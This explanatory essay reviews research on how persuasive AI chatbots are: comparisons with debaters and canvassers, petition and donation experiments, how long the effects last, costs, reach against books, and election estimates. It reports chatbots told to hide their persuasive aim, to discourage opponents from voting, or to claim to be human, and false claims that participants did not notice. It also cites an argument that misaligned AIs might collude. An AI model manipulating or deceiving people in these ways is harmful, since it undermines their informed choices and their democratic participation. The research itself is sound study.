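The American chatbots were also told to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. Supporters of the chatbot's candidate rated their likelihood of voting about 2.5 points higher after the conversation. At least half of them had already put it at 100% and could not go higher, and the effect was larger among the rest. The attempt to discourage opponents had no detectable effect. In Canada, the chatbots did not clearly make even their own side more likely to vote.

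### AI against practised human persuaders

Huang and Wang's review of 121 experiments, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found no difference between earlier AI systems and human communicators in their influence on attitudes or actual behaviour. Most human communicators in experiments are not experts, though, so a fairer test of recent models would compare them with more skilled people.

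Researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities recruited such opponents for the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about one of ten British policy proposals. They rated their agreement with the proposal before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI, without being told which it was. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

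The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debating champions. The "selected laypeople" were the best of 1,154 people who competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

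| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI was more persuasive than any of the human groups. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups.

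The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. After about eight hours with this tool, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which was not statistically significant.

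Restricting the AI to shorter, slower messages made much more difference. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

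This suggests that the AI won mainly because it could say more in the time available, and its slower version made far fewer factual claims. But the researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show how much each mattered. The rules also made it harder for the humans to keep up by banning pasted text. The ban kept AI-written messages out of the human conversations but also prevented the debaters from using prepared paragraphs.

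A pamphlet writer can spend months on thousands of words, and readers receive them all at once. The AI's lead over people typing against the clock is therefore little evidence of whether it would beat a well-written pamphlet on the same subject.

The persuasion in these experiments was not always persuasion in the strict sense, because participants could reject a false claim only if they noticed it. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05), and false claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as true ones.

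### Donating to a charity

The same research team tested whether the AI could get people to donate money. They worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants talked to an AI, to one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, or to an AI about an unrelated subject. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI increased donations by 21.3% of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6%, or about 7 pence. The AI raised more than the canvassers partly because the share of people who donated was six percentage points higher, and partly because donors gave about 13 pence more.

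Unlike a rating on a scale, a donation costs the giver money. But participants were giving up only part of a £1 bonus from the researchers. Between 2016 and 2023, AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 people, an average of about £36 each. Giving £36 of one's own money probably takes more trust, and the experiment cannot show whether the AI would keep its lead with donations of that size.

The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar medium. Much of their skill presumably lies in tone of voice, facial expression and knowing when to pause, none of which they could use in a text chat. A charity deciding whether to replace doorstep canvassers with a chatbot would need to compare the chatbot with canvassers working on doorsteps.

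### Signing a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on political action with 14,779 British adults. The experiments used real petitions from organisations such as the Woodland Trust, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and Compassion in World Farming. Their subjects included protecting trees, changing the voting system and ending the suffering of mother pigs.

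Each participant talked to an AI for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the researchers told the AI to persuade the participant to sign a particular petition without revealing this aim. The control group discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling. Participants who then said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

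The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used newer models, but it also used different instructions and some different petitions, so the larger effect does not show that AI became more persuasive in those six months.

The first experiment also measured other kinds of help for the organisations behind the petitions. The conversations raised donations by 8 pence per person on average. Participants could also raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks. This effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. Clicking was the most tedious of these tasks, so the weak result is a reason to be cautious about assuming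 that AI conversation increases actions that take sustained effort.

The signatures imply a persuasion rate of at least 12.8% in the first experiment and 19.7% in the second, if everyone in the treatment groups paid attention to the conversation. These are minimum figures because the persuasion rate leaves out people who would have signed anyway. If, say, 20% of people would have signed without any persuasion, the rates would be

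12.8/(1 − 0.2) = 16.0% and 19.7/(1 − 0.2) ≈ 24.6%

This is at least in the same range as Gosnell's registration cards (13.4%) and the New Haven canvassers (15.6%), but the comparison favours the AI. The New Haven voters had to remember the canvasser's visit and go to a polling station on a later day, whereas the petition could be signed in a few clicks when the conversation ended. Signing a petition about trees also does not require giving up support for anything else, while a voter who switches to Harris has to abandon Trump.

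Even so, the petition results are better evidence of influence than opinion ratings. Participants may change a rating to please the experimenters or to seem open-minded. They are less likely to give a campaigning organisation their name and email address for those reasons, because they will then receive its emails. The researchers also reviewed other randomised experiments on petition signing, including studies of face-to-face canvassing, and found effects comparable to theirs and often smaller.

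### Changing minds and getting people to act

In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. They compared 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second, and measured how each affected support for the petition and signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither figure was statistically different from zero.

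These correlations are weaker evidence than one might expect from the large number of participants, because each is based on only 15 or eight data points. With eight strategies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderately strong relationship. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any relationship harder to find. And since the researchers compared strategies rather than people, those who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

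Comparing particular instructions gives more convincing evidence. Telling the AI to give facts about the issue changed opinions effectively, as it had in the *Science* study. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition almost three times as much as varied instructions did (0.20 and 0.07 on a standardised scale), but the two approaches raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, it was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

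Other strategies were designed to get people to act. In one, the AI helped participants plan exactly when, where and how they would sign, which raised signing by 21.2 points. In another, the AI led them from general agreement to increasingly specific promises, which raised signing by 20.6 points. A combined strategy, in which the AI could choose among all the techniques, had the largest effect, at 23.7 points.

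Hackenburg and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing persuasion, which means winning over someone who disagrees or is unsure, from mobilisation, which means getting someone who already agrees to act. In their exploratory analysis, the AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but it increased signing mostly among people who had.

Someone who has long disliked the way farmers treat pigs, but has never signed anything about it, may sign a petition if asked directly and given a link. They don't need more facts about pigs. A farmer who thinks the complaints are exaggerated might learn something from the facts and soften a little, but still be far from signing.

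Lin and colleagues found a similar division in the American election experiment. The chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among people who favoured the opposing candidate, but they mostly made supporters of their own candidate more likely to say they would vote. Both effects can win votes, so a campaign that measured only how far its chatbot moved opponents' opinions could miss much of its effect on supporters.

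The AI's success in the Save the Children experiment is consistent with this, because the researchers told it to give concrete facts about what an individual donation would achieve, not to argue about children's welfare in general. They did so partly because earlier work had found that such facts help people to act. The best instruction for changing an opinion may therefore be a poor choice for raising money. The *Science* study's findings about which models and instructions persuade best all concern opinions, so they may not apply to behaviour.

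### What remains after months

Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month after the conversation, and 84% replied. To estimate how much of the effect had lasted, they compared each person's immediate change with the change that remained at the follow-up:

later change = *a* + *b* × immediate change + *c* × starting rating

Both changes are measured from the starting rating. A *b* of 1 means the immediate change lasted in full, and a *b* of 0 means it disappeared. For candidate preference, *b* was 0.34, so about a third of the change seemed to remain.

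With this method, a careless starting rating can look like a lasting change. If somebody whose real position is 50 enters 40 at the start, they will probably give answers closer to 50 both after the conversation and a month later, even if the conversation did nothing. Including the starting rating in the equation reduces this problem but does not remove it.

A direct follow-up comparison between people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and those who had talked to the pro-Trump one avoids the problem. It gave a similar figure, with 26% of the original difference in candidate preference remaining, but this remaining difference was too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Intentions to vote for Harris still differed significantly between the groups, but intentions to vote for Trump did not differ at all.

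*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes a follow-up from September 2026, in which 2,782 people rated the British policy proposals again five to ten months after discussing them. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

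About 85% of the AI's effect disappeared, though it was still 1.5 points ahead of the humans. In the original results, a quarter of an hour with a chatbot moved people by about 13 points on a political question, but for most of the following year the true effect may have been closer to two or three points.

Much of the effect is probably lost early. In the *Science* study, about a third of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect had kept shrinking by two thirds every month, it would have been too small to measure after ten months, but about a seventh of the AI's effect still remained in the later study. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. Perhaps most participants soon drifted back to their old opinion, while a few really changed their minds.

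The remaining effect, though small, suggests that participants had not merely said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to say it again up to ten months later.

The researchers gave participants from the donation experiment another £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave, and there was no detectable difference between the two. The estimated difference was 1.4 pence in the AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0 pence, so a modest lasting advantage is possible. The second decision also differed slightly from the first, because some people may have felt they had already done their share.

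Fading matters less for some actions than for opinions. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor forgets it, a signature still counts after the signer has forgotten the petition, and a vote counts however soon the voter regrets it. A persuader who wants a single action at a known time therefore needs an effect that lasts only until then. Getting people to eat less meat, take a medicine every day or stay loyal to a political party requires an effect that lasts for years, and the follow-ups give little reason to think that a single conversation would achieve this.

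People often talk to chatbots more than once. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen an effect, or people might tire of hearing the same case. These experiments cannot show which, because the follow-ups measured the remaining effect without giving people another persuasive conversation.

### Paying people to listen

Participants in the petition and expert-persuader experiments earned about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of a person's time cost about £2. The AI raised an extra 21 pence for Save the Children. The researchers were testing persuasion, and nobody could donate more than £1, but the result still depends heavily on paid attention that a charity would normally have to attract itself.

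In the *Science* study, people usually stayed well beyond the point at which they could have left with full pay, so payment alone does not explain why they stayed. Many people seem willing to continue a conversation once it has started. Starting one is harder, because someone who receives an unexpected political message can delete it without reading it. People who join online survey panels may also be unusually willing to discuss politics with a stranger.

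Outside an experiment, people may already know the person or AI trying to persuade them. Someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year may trust its recommendation more than an unfamiliar AI's, or may have learned from its mistakes to check what it says. The human experts were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a doctor or an old friend might be much more persuasive than a debating champion.

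Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, but their use of it is poor evidence that it works. A useful field study would randomly select voters or customers for a chatbot to contact and compare them with people who were not selected. It would count everyone the chatbot tried to reach, including those who never replied.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) describes what happened after the petition website Change.org gave petition writers an AI writing tool. The tool changed what they wrote, but their petitions were no more likely to receive a comment within 30 days or to reach ten signatures, and in some cases they did worse.

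This result does not contradict the petition experiments, because visitors to Change.org read a fixed text, could not discuss it with an AI, and were not paid to read it. In the experiments, every participant in the treatment groups talked about one petition for several minutes and was then immediately invited to sign it. On the website, better wording can only influence people who open the petition's page.

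## Whether AI text reaches further than books and media

Very few books have ever had as many readers as AI chatbots now have weekly users. But those users ask about different things, so only a fraction of them receive any particular message. Whether AI text reaches further than print therefore depends on whether one compares whole channels, such as all chatbot use and all newspapers, or single messages, such as one campaign and one pamphlet.

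### Channel against channel

Earlier in 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and on 28 July The Information reported that the number was close to a billion. If each account belongs to a different person, a billion users is roughly one in eight people alive.

These users also receive a lot of text. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* summarises a working paper by researchers from OpenAI and Harvard, which found that users of the consumer plans sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. If the average reply was 200 words long, which is only a guess, they received 500 billion words a day, equivalent to about six million copies of an 80,000-word book. That is about 2.3 billion copies a year. Americans bought about 780 million printed books in 2024, according to the market researcher Circana.

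Most of this text has little to do with public affairs. In the paper's sample of about 1.1 million conversations, practical guidance accounted for about 29% of use, writing for 24%, and seeking information for 24%, up from 14% a year earlier. Tutoring makes up roughly 10% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The writing category includes emails and other messages that users draft or edit for other people, so some of ChatGPT's text reaches people who have never used it.

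Fewer people get news from chatbots than from older channels. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the University of Oxford, although Press Gazette notes that it was not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 54% used social media and video networks for news, 52% used television, and 51% used news organisations' websites and apps. Adding chatbots to social media and video raised the combined total only from 54% to 56%, so most people who get news from chatbots seem to get it from social media or video as well.

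People who use chatbots for news may depend heavily on the chatbot's wording. Only 4% of them regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

### Old books in proportion

Circulation figures from past centuries look small partly because there were fewer people. Sceptics accept at most one copy of *Common Sense* for every 33 colonists, but even that would mean about 10 million copies within a year in today's United States. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* sold 300,000 copies in its first year, when the population was about 24 million, equivalent to about 4 million copies now.

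Many people in those populations could not read. About half of the 2.5 million colonists were children, and about a fifth of the population was enslaved and mostly kept from learning to read. That leaves about a million free adults, with one copy of *Common Sense* for every 13 of them. If five people read or heard each copy, which is again a guess, the pamphlet reached more than a third of free adults. It would be very unusual for a political message in any medium to reach a third of American adults today.

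Differences in how long texts last make the comparison harder. Publishers have produced five to seven billion Bibles over more than five centuries, an average of about ten million a year. ChatGPT gains far more users than that in a year, but usually only one person reads a chatbot's reply, and only once, while a Bible can stay in a family for generations. Companies also replace their models every year or two, and a model's habits of wording or opinion will disappear with it unless its successor shares them.

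### Receiving and accepting a message

Even a message with a huge circulation has no effect on people who ignore it. The political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), therefore divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and must then accept it:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, if received)

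Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also better at recognising and rejecting those that conflict with their views. Suppose someone with little interest in politics has a 10% chance of receiving a message and a 50% chance of accepting it if they receive it. Their chance of changing their mind is then 5%. For someone with moderate interest, the figures might be 50% and 30%, which gives 15%. An enthusiast might be 90% likely to receive the message but only 5% likely to accept it, which gives 4.5%. On these figures, people with moderate interest are the easiest to persuade.

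Experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot ensure that nearly all of them receive its message, so these experiments measure only how likely people are to accept it. Outside an experiment, a campaign's chatbot would probably attract mostly enthusiasts, who may be the least likely to accept what it says.

### What it costs to change a mind

Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to estimate both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They first compared chatbots with videos of people in two experiments with a total of 10,417 participants.

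The first experiment was about whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that American state colleges charge state residents. Some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported the policy. Others talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which claimed to be human in half the conversations and identified itself as an AI in the rest. A control group watched an unrelated video. The researchers based the chatbot's instructions on training materials for door-to-door canvassers and chose the teacher's video because it had worked well in earlier research.

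On a 1-to-5 index, the chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to benefits by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects had fallen to 0.21 and 0.20. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be human. Both the chatbot and the video raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points at the follow-up.

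The second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds on the tuition policy, transgender people's access to toilets and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the advertisements won people over about equally well, though the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale.

Chen and colleagues then estimated what each method would cost outside an experiment. They placed advertisements on Meta's social networks inviting people to talk to a chatbot, some offering a $1 payment and some not, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. For video, they used the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

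| Method | Cost per person exposed | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisement with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The last column is the cost per person divided by the effect, so a $2.39 conversation that persuades 5% of people costs about $48 per person persuaded. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the top of the chatbot range is $75 in the journal version. Chen and colleagues call the people persuaded "votes", but the experiments measured support for a policy.

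The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because the researchers assumed that the video would keep only 1% of its survey effect in real life, where viewers may not pay attention, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would survive, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. At 14%, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost between about $340 and $530.

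The chatbot arguably deserves a smaller discount, since everyone counted as having a conversation made at least one statement. But of the 102 conversations the $1 offer produced, only 73 included a second statement from the user. Counting only those 73 raises the cost from $53 to about $73.

The researchers concluded that chatbots are much harder to use on a large scale than advertisements. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so reaching all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement with the $1 offer, and 73 of them, or 0.9%, had a conversation with at least two statements. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would lead to 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people.

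However, the advantage of video, like its cost, depends on the share of the experimental effect that is assumed. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million people. At 1% of the experimental effect, the advertising would persuade 21,000 of them, or about 0.05%, which is close to the 0.04% for the Meta invitation. At 14%, it would persuade 294,000, and the conclusion about scale would be much stronger.

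Newer models are better at the second of Zaller's steps. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two more experiments with 19,145 people. In August 2025, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, they moved people by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The 5.9 figure is less reliable because a technical fault blanked out the video, so the researchers adapted a result from their previous study.

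The newer chatbots also wrote more, a median of 614 words per conversation compared with 281 in the earlier study's second experiment, so better arguments may not explain all of the improvement. Telling them to use information did not make them more persuasive overall. It helped Claude and Grok somewhat, but in the second of the new experiments it reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. The earlier finding that facts persuade best may therefore depend on the model.

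These effects were measured immediately after the conversation. If the lasting effect has grown by the same proportion as the immediate effect on the tuition policy, the cost per person persuaded would fall by about a third, to between $32 and $49. But the improvement would not make more people click on the invitation.

### Who already has people's attention

Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI's influence on elections will stay small because political messages compete with much else for people's attention, and people are sceptical of them. People already avoid or discount politicians and newspapers they distrust, and Simon expects them to treat chatbots similarly.

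The 2024 elections offer some support for Simon's view. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) review the evidence and conclude that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. This is good evidence against the more dramatic predictions, but weaker evidence about small effects, which would be hard to notice, and about later elections, since the models and the number of people using them have changed.

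The main reply to Simon is that many people already bring political questions to chatbots uninvited. AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a representative survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked for information directly relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. To start that many conversations, a campaign would have to show Chen and colleagues' Meta advertisement to well over ten times as many people.

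The institute also ran experiments in which 2,858 people used either a chatbot or a search engine to research political topics such as immigration and vaccines. Both groups ended up believing more true claims and fewer false ones, and they improved by almost the same amount, even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. The result is reassuring about knowledge, but it does not rule out persuasion, because a voter who learned only true facts could still change sides if those facts all favoured one party.

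Simon's argument therefore applies well to a party or foreign government that has to get voters into a conversation, but much less to a company that runs an assistant voters already consult. *Believe Me* raises the concern that people may not know whether the systems they use for information are "honest brokers" or advancing somebody else's aims.

Outsiders can also try to reach these users. OpenAI said that its trial of advertising in ChatGPT passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under six weeks. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) predicts that people will increasingly write online content to get it into AI systems' answers, as they already do with search engines. A web page with few human readers could then influence many people through a chatbot that draws on it.

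### One lean in millions of conversations

A chatbot can pick up a political lean from its training, even if the company behind it runs no campaign. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see the answers as leaning left. The study measured readers' perceptions, and readers could be wrong about what a neutral answer would look like.

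A shared lean matters because it does not average out. Imagine 10,000 people who each ask a different friend for advice, where each friend typically leans 10 points to the left or right, independently of the others. The average lean of the advice will typically be about

10/√10,000 = 0.1 points

If all 10,000 people instead consult one assistant that leans 10 points left, the average lean is 10 points. In practice the contrast is smaller, because friends watch the same television and belong to the same parties, so their leanings are correlated.

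Experiments suggest that a biased AI writing assistant can influence its users. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Participants whose assistant suggested text arguing for one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey shifted in the same direction. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two similar experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not reduce its influence. The assistant also influenced people more than similar suggestions shown as static text did.

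In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar policies and the division of a city budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Participants who talked to a liberal or conservative chatbot moved towards its side, even when it was not their own party's. But the researchers had deliberately biased these chatbots and chosen policies on which few people had firm opinions. An ordinary model's bias may be much weaker, and voters usually know more about general-election candidates than about an obscure policy.

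A chatbot's slant, repeated over millions of conversations, resembles a widely read book in that many people receive the same influence from the same source. But a book's readers all see its argument, while a chatbot's slant might affect only which facts it mentions first or which objections it leaves out. Someone who asks it for a soup recipe probably will not encounter the slant at all. A school textbook or an encyclopedia may be a better comparison, since people consult these for facts without expecting to be persuaded.

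The company can also change the lean for everybody at once by updating the model. A publisher cannot revise the copies on people's shelves.

### AI-written text on the web

AI also writes articles and posts that people read without using a chatbot, and these can be persuasive. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) tested articles from foreign propaganda campaigns on 8,221 Americans. An article's main claim won agreement from 24% of people who hadn't read the article, 47% of those who read the original, and 44% of those who read a version by GPT-3, which was already an old model.

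Writing was never the hardest part of spreading propaganda, though. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that generative AI gives people who spread disinformation "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". If AI doubles the number of articles while people spend the same amount of time reading, the average article will have half as many readers. The extra articles increase the total influence of AI text only if they displace human-written articles, or if they are more persuasive than the articles they displace.

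### Rival persuaders

When both sides use chatbots, their effects may partly cancel out. If one side reaches a share *p* of voters and moves them by *a* points, while the other reaches a share *q* and moves them by *b* points the other way, the net effect is roughly

*p* × *a* − *q* × *b*

If rival campaigns have equal reach and equally persuasive models, the net effect is zero, even if many individuals have changed their minds. But some models are more persuasive than others. In Chen and colleagues' later experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinions on the minimum wage by 16.7 points and Grok 4 by 10.7. If rival campaigns used these two models and each reached 1% of voters, the net effect would be only 0.06 points. An advantage in reach can matter more than a better model. If both campaigns used a model with an effect of 15 points, but one reached 2% of voters and the other 1%, the net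 effect would be 0.15 points.

The formula assumes that effects add up, and experiments in which a person talks to only one chatbot cannot test this. Someone who hears both sides might become harder to persuade, or might remember only the second. Competition also does not correct a lean that all the leading models share.

Opposing persuasion efforts could cancel out without leaving voters better informed. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, describes a pessimistic scenario in which each side competes to find, misrepresent or invent facts and get them into the language models. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that much more capable future systems might not be able to catch each other's lies, even if they argued against each other instead of colluding.

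### The 2026 midterm elections

The US midterm elections are on 3 November 2026, so as of early October it is too soon to know whether chatbots will affect the results.

The results alone will not reveal much either, because any effect is likely to be small. Suppose a campaign randomly chooses which voters see an invitation to talk to its chatbot. If 0.9% of them accept, as on Meta, and the conversation persuades 5% of those who do, support rises by about 0.044 percentage points among everyone invited. With evenly divided voters, an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level would require about

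2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.00044² ≈ 20 million

people in each group. A cheaper design would wait until people had accepted the invitation and then randomly give them either a political conversation or one about something else. With a 5-point effect, it would need only about 1,600 people in each group. It would show how well the chatbot persuades volunteers, and the campaign could separately count how many people volunteer.

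### A worked estimate

The following estimate is an illustration, not a forecast. It multiplies four quantities:

people reached × share exposed × persuasion rate × share of the effect that lasts

Take a country of 50 million voters where everyone who uses a chatbot uses the same one, and it leans towards one party. The AI Security Institute's figures imply that about 41% of British voters used chatbots in 2024 (13% divided by 32%), which would be about 20 million people here. If half of them already support the party, the chatbot reaches 10 million people whom it could win over. Assume that 32% of them ask it about the election. Assume also that it persuades 4% of those, as the pro-Harris chatbot did, and that a third of the effect lasts until election day. The result is

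10,000,000 × 0.32 × 0.04 × 1/3 ≈ 43,000

or about 0.09% of the electorate. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low value | Voters changed | High value | Voters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 5 million | 21,000 | 20 million | 85,000 |
| Share exposed | 0.9% | 1,200 | 32% | 43,000 |
| Persuasion rate | 0.5% | 5,300 | 10% | 107,000 |
| Share that lasts | 15% | 19,000 | 100% | 128,000 |

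The share exposed makes the biggest difference, much more than doubling the number of users. Its low value is the response to the Meta invitation and its high value is the share of chatbot users who sought election information, so this row roughly compares a campaign that has to attract people with an assistant they already consult.

The persuasion rate is the most uncertain of the assistant's numbers. The 4% comes from a chatbot that was openly trying to persuade people, and the 0.5% is a guess at the effect of a mild lean. If the true rate were 0.1%, the assistant would change about 1,100 votes, slightly fewer than the campaign. But a conversation on polling day might keep nearly all its effect until the person votes.

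The same calculation works for a book. *Common Sense* may have sold one copy for every 33 colonists. A political book that sold one copy for every 33 voters in this country would sell about 1.5 million copies. If each copy had one reader, half the readers were already convinced, and the persuasion rate and lasting share were the same as the assistant's, the book would change about 10,000 votes. To match the assistant's 43,000, it would have to persuade 17% of its unconvinced readers. That is possible for a book that holds their attention for hours, though nobody has measured such a rate. If five people read or heard each copy, persuading 4% of the unconvinced would be more than enough.
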